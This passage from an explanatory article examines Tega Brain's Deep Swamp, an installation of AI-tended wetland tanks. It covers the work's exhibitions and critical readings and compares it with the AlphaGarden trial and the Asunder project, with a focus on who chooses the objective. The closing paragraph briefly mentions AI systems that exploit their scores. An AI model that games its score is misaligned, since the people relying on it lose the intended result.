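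Several critics want more people involved in choosing the objective. Eric Higgs, an ecologist and philosopher, told Yong that conservation works only when people are invested in caring for their land, and that the wildness creator is "a denial of that". SEI wants communities in the Meghna basin to help make the monitoring tools because they know the floods, fish migrations and crop cycles. Involving more people could make the choice of objective fairer, although they would still disagree about it.

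Brain's 2021 slides extend the question beyond people by asking how to judge success and failure from "multispecies and multi-temporal perspectives". Roudavski and Brock offer a practical version in their work on artificial nesting hollows, where they treat trees as the designers, birds as the clients and humans as attentive helpers. A bird can reject a hollow by not nesting in it, which is better evidence of what suits the bird than any photograph. But when the water level that suits the bird drowns the reeds, a person still has to decide which of them to treat as the client.

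## Where it was shown and how it was read

### Shanghai, Guangzhou and New York

*Deep Swamp* first appeared at Chronus Art Center in Shanghai, in a group exhibition that ran from 21 July to 21 October 2018. The curator, Zhang Ga, built the show around the idea that the world is "machinic". Chronus Art Center's exhibition text, *Machines Are Not Alone* (2018), describes rivers, trees, animals and people as machines in an abstract sense, because they are interconnected systems. This was an odd setting for Brain, whose essay from the same year argues that the environment is not a system. She told NYU Tandon that seeing the environment as data or a model is "just one way" to look at it. Their views may be closer than they sound, since Zhang Ga also rejects a mechanistic worldview and wants everything to receive "respect and care".

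The second showing was at the Guangdong Museum of Art, in the 6th Guangzhou Triennial, from 21 December 2018 to 10 March 2019. The triennial took its title, "As We May Think: Feedforward", from a 1945 essay in which the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk-sized device for storing and searching a person's books and records. Wang Shaoqiang directed the triennial. Angelique Spaninks, Philipp Ziegler and Zhang Ga each curated part of the main exhibition, and Zhang Ga's part continued "Machines Are Not Alone".

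The press release in Randian's *As We May Think* (2018) lists Brain as an artist, but that alone doesn't prove that her work was shown at the triennial. It also lists Zach Blas and Jemima Wyman, and Blas reports in *As We May Think, Feedforward* that China's Ministry of Culture banned their piece two weeks before the opening. Better evidence is a caption in lecture slides from JKU, a university in Linz, that places *Deep Swamp* at the triennial.

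Zhang Ga's project also went to Zagreb that winter, but the artist list in KONTEJNER's *Machines Are Not Alone* gives Brain's contribution as *Being Radiotropic*, a work from 2015, rather than *Deep Swamp*. The Zagreb and Guangzhou shows overlapped for almost two months, so one set of tanks could not have been in both.

The third showing was in "The Question of Intelligence", an exhibition curated by Christiane Paul at The New School's Kellen Gallery in New York. More than a dozen artists explored what intelligence is and whether machines can have it. The exhibition opened on 7 February 2020 and was due to close on 8 April. The New School announced that *Deep Swamp* was "premiering in the US". NYU Tandon left out "in the US" in its own notice, which makes New York look like the first showing, although NYU Tandon had itself reported the Shanghai debut in 2018.

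The gallery suspended the exhibition because of COVID-19, and The New School cancelled the tour that Brain was to help lead on 2 April. It is unclear whether anyone left the tanks running during the closure, which could have been a good test of the three agents' ability to keep their plants alive unattended.

Deep Swamp's last showing seems to have been in New York. The Brain wetland on display at the Smithsonian until July 2022 was her earlier work with the washing machines, according to NYU Tandon's *Tega Brain's Coin-Operated Wetland is a call to action*.

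### Four readings

Chronus told visitors that Brain's project would "explore a sustainable way of living with the local wetland system". The center had already sent out this description on 10 July 2018, eleven days before the opening, so it probably reflects a plan rather than what the tanks did. "Local" may mean that Brain intended to use plants from around Shanghai, since Zhang Ga wanted each version of the show to be rooted in its location. The rest of the description fits the installation less well. None of the three agents has sustainability as its objective, and people don't live with these wetlands in any practical sense. Visitors look at the wetlands, and the agent Nicholas may count the visitors.

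David Shaw gives the most hopeful reading in an article for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. Brain had spoken at one of the institute's online events during the pandemic. Shaw writes that each tank survives through "a lively process of negotiation between environment and technology" rather than a rigid search for ideal conditions.

Calling this a negotiation is partly right. Brain's description doesn't mention a correct amount of fog fixed in advance, so the settings depend on how these particular plants respond. But a thermostat also responds to the room it heats, and few people would call that a negotiation, in which both sides have some say in what counts as a good result. The plants can change Harrison's score but not its objective, and when they die, the agent just scores a different photograph.

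Shaw also says the work illustrates the shortcomings of thinking about environments as systems. This reading fits the installation much better, though it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a negotiation. Three programs searching for the best settings for a glass box are an example of the systems view, and the work shows the flaws in that view by putting it into practice.

A version closer to Shaw's description would let the plants change the standard. Someone could retrain Harrison's classifier every month on photographs of its own tank, sorted by whether new shoots appeared in the following weeks. If the plants then spread in a way that looked nothing like a Flickr marsh, the agent would start to favour that growth. This would suit Brain's aim of including more than human agendas in a system's metrics, but a person would still have chosen new shoots as the measure.

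Research on stormwater offers firmer support for a hopeful view. Zhang and Cantrell note that the agent in the Norfolk simulation could keep its ponds at depths that suit wetland species. Those species benefit in the simulation because the designers included water depth in the reward. Zhang and Cantrell also imagine many drainage systems, each run by an agent with slightly different priorities, that affect one another and create new water patterns and habitats. Brain's agents also have different priorities, but each has its own tank, so they probably don't affect one another.

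Paul's reading is more cautious. She told Xiao that *Deep Swamp* "playfully asks questions about optimization" at a time of ecological calamity. This reading fits the control loop and assumes nothing about the plants. When Xiao asked whether such techniques were in use or just a utopian vision, Paul gave the example of TerraSentia, a robot that measures corn plants to help agronomists breed better crops. Unlike Harrison, TerraSentia leaves the decisions to the agronomists.

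Miranda Zúñiga was interested in how the artworks in the New York show responded to one another's sounds. The chain he describes began with David Rokeby's program, which spoke its poetry aloud. Across the gallery, another work picked up the words through a microphone and turned them into a projected map of ideas. *Deep Swamp* also had a voice, which the microphone may have picked up, but there is no sign that Brain's agents could detect sound. If they worked only from photographs, sound could affect them only by changing what people did in front of a camera.

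### AlphaGarden against the gardeners

The other garden in the New York show was *AlphaGarden*, by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg and collaborators. The plants stayed in a greenhouse in California, and visitors followed them on a screen. The garden was a polyculture, with several crops growing together in one bed. An early technical paper, *AlphaGarden* (2021), describes how the robot pruned the plants using rules it had learned in a simulator.

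Goldberg's group later compared AlphaGarden with human gardeners, a comparison nobody has made for *Deep Swamp*. In *Can Machines Garden?*, Adebola, Parikh and colleagues (2023) divided a 3 by 1.5 metre bed into two halves with mirrored layouts. Each half had sixteen plants, two each of eight kinds, including kale, borage, turnip and lettuce. Greenhouse staff with an average of ten years' experience looked after one half, and AlphaGarden looked after the other. The researchers ran the trial twice, for 60 days each time.

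The team measured water use and two properties of the plants. Coverage is the share of the bed under leaves. Diversity is a measure of how evenly the different kinds share that cover, after an adjustment for size:

*v*ₖ = *c*ₖ · (*R* / *R*ₖ)²

Here *c*ₖ is the coverage of plant type *k*, *R*ₖ is the largest radius that type normally reaches, and *R* is the average of those radii over all types. A type that grows to half the average radius has its coverage multiplied by four, so small plants aren't penalized for their size. The team then applied an entropy function to the adjusted values, which is highest when they are all equal.

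| Cycle | Gardener | Coverage | Diversity | Water (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | 0.78 | 0.94 | 413.5 |
| 1 | AlphaGarden | 0.81 | 0.80 | 260.6 |
| 2 | Staff | 0.72 | 0.94 | at least 274.1 |
| 2 | AlphaGarden | 0.67 | 0.97 | about 154.8 |

Adebola and colleagues conclude that AlphaGarden matched the staff on coverage and diversity while using 37% less water in the first cycle and at least 44% less in the second. Their claim that it "passed the Turing Test for gardening" is generous, since there were only two pairs of gardens, and in the first pair the robot's half was clearly less diverse. People also helped the robot, sometimes by making the cuts themselves or adjusting the pruning tool. In the second cycle the software selected 45 plants for pruning, but 15 went unpruned because of missing cutting points or other errors.

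The water saving is the most impressive result, but AI may have contributed little to it. The staff used a hose and watered when they saw fit. In the first cycle, AlphaGarden's half had a drip emitter over each plant, which ran for 60 seconds at seven every morning regardless of the soil's condition. Staff with the same emitters and a timer might have saved just as much.

The 44% is also less certain than the 37%. In the second cycle, the robot's water meter failed and someone accidentally reset the staff's meter on day 47, so the robot's water use is an estimate and the staff's is a minimum. The estimate includes 42 litres for roughly the first 45 days, but the published schedule would have used about 171 litres at the first cycle's flow rates. The team excluded water used during germination, transplanting and thinning from the comparison, which might explain the gap.

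A large improvement in the simulator didn't carry over to the greenhouse, which bears directly on Brain's doubts about modelling nature. In the simulator, planting the slow growers first raised average coverage on day 50 from 0.71 to 0.90. When the team did this in the second cycle, final coverage was lower than in the first on both sides of the bed. The season had also changed, so the planting schedule may not be the cause.

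AlphaGarden's scores are still much better proxies than resemblance to a painting, because they measure something about the plants. But they don't determine what the garden is for. The trial didn't compare the weight or taste of the harvest, which many lettuce growers would want to know.

### *Asunder*, from tanks to regions

A year after *Deep Swamp*, Brain made the same argument on a much larger scale in *Asunder*, a collaboration with the artists and engineers Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén. Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts commissioned the work for the city's 2019 biennale and included it in an exhibition about AI curated by Paul Feigelfeld and Marlies Wirth, according to the museum. *Asunder* is a fictional "environmental manager" that redesigns parts of the planet. We Make Money Not Art's *Asunder. Could AI save the environment?* lists the Arctic, the Brazilian rainforest, Silicon Valley,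 Dubai and Vienna among them.

The system takes satellite, climate and geological data for a region, generates an altered landscape, then simulates and assesses the effects. transmediale's *Asunder* describes a display with the region's satellite history on the left, the computation in the middle and the proposed "solution" on the right. The stated aim is to keep the Earth within planetary boundaries, the limits scientists have proposed for pressures such as climate change and biodiversity loss. The plans include moving cities and rivers, straightening coastlines and combining nations.

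*Deep Swamp* avoids one hard problem by giving each objective its own tank. Harrison never has to give up any naturalness so that Hans can have a better picture. In *Asunder*, competing aims apply to the same land, and Biennale Warszawa's *Asunder* explains that the system combines human and nonhuman agendas and weights them "in different ways". A simple version would be

*J* = *w*·*H* + (1 − *w*)·*N*,

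where *H* is how well a plan serves people, *N* is how well it serves everything else, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. This formula is an illustration, not the artists' own. With *w* near 1, Dubai stays where it is. With *w* near 0, removing it may well score highest. As with plant health in Hans's score, someone has to choose the weight.

Sivanesan (2019), in *Data Science Friction*, draws much the same conclusion. He argues that automating environmental management underscores the politics involved instead of neutralizing it, and he links *Asunder* to both Brain's essay and the wildness creator paper. We Make Money Not Art goes further, saying the work makes clear that ecosystems are too fragile and complex for mathematical optimization. *Asunder* can't establish that. A plan to remove a city might arise because the ecosystem is too complex to optimize, or merely because the scoring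 has no penalty for making people homeless, and the artists had good reason to leave the absurd plans in.

Both writers also point to the energy that the work's 144-processor computer uses. Sivanesan calls it a contradiction that the computing needed to understand an environment also changes that environment. The point is fair, but it would count against a real system only if the computing did more damage than the system's decisions prevented.

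*Asunder* has been easier to move than *Deep Swamp*. After Vienna it went to transmediale, a media-art festival in Berlin, and to Warsaw in 2022. The Onassis Foundation's *Excerpts from Asunder* records a video version in an Athens park, which needed neither the computer nor plants.

### How far the work has travelled

Nearly everyone who has written about *Deep Swamp* works in art, design or education, and many of them were connected to Brain or to one of the shows. Miranda Zúñiga's post and Shaw's article are the main outside responses, and both cover it among several other works. It also seems to be a fairly minor piece in Brain's career. The biography on her gallery's page, *Tega Brain*, mentions her smell-based dating service and her work on carbon offsets, but not *Deep Swamp*.

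Brain has had some contact with AI researchers. The Ars Electronica (2020) programme lists her at an online conference on AI and ecology alongside Carla Gomes and Claire Monteleoni, computer scientists who apply machine learning to environmental problems. The programme doesn't show whether she discussed *Deep Swamp*.

AI safety researchers do not appear to have discussed *Deep Swamp*, except perhaps in passing on a forum. They already have many examples of systems that exploit a score, usually with code and measurements that the installation lacks, so they would have little reason to look for more in art.
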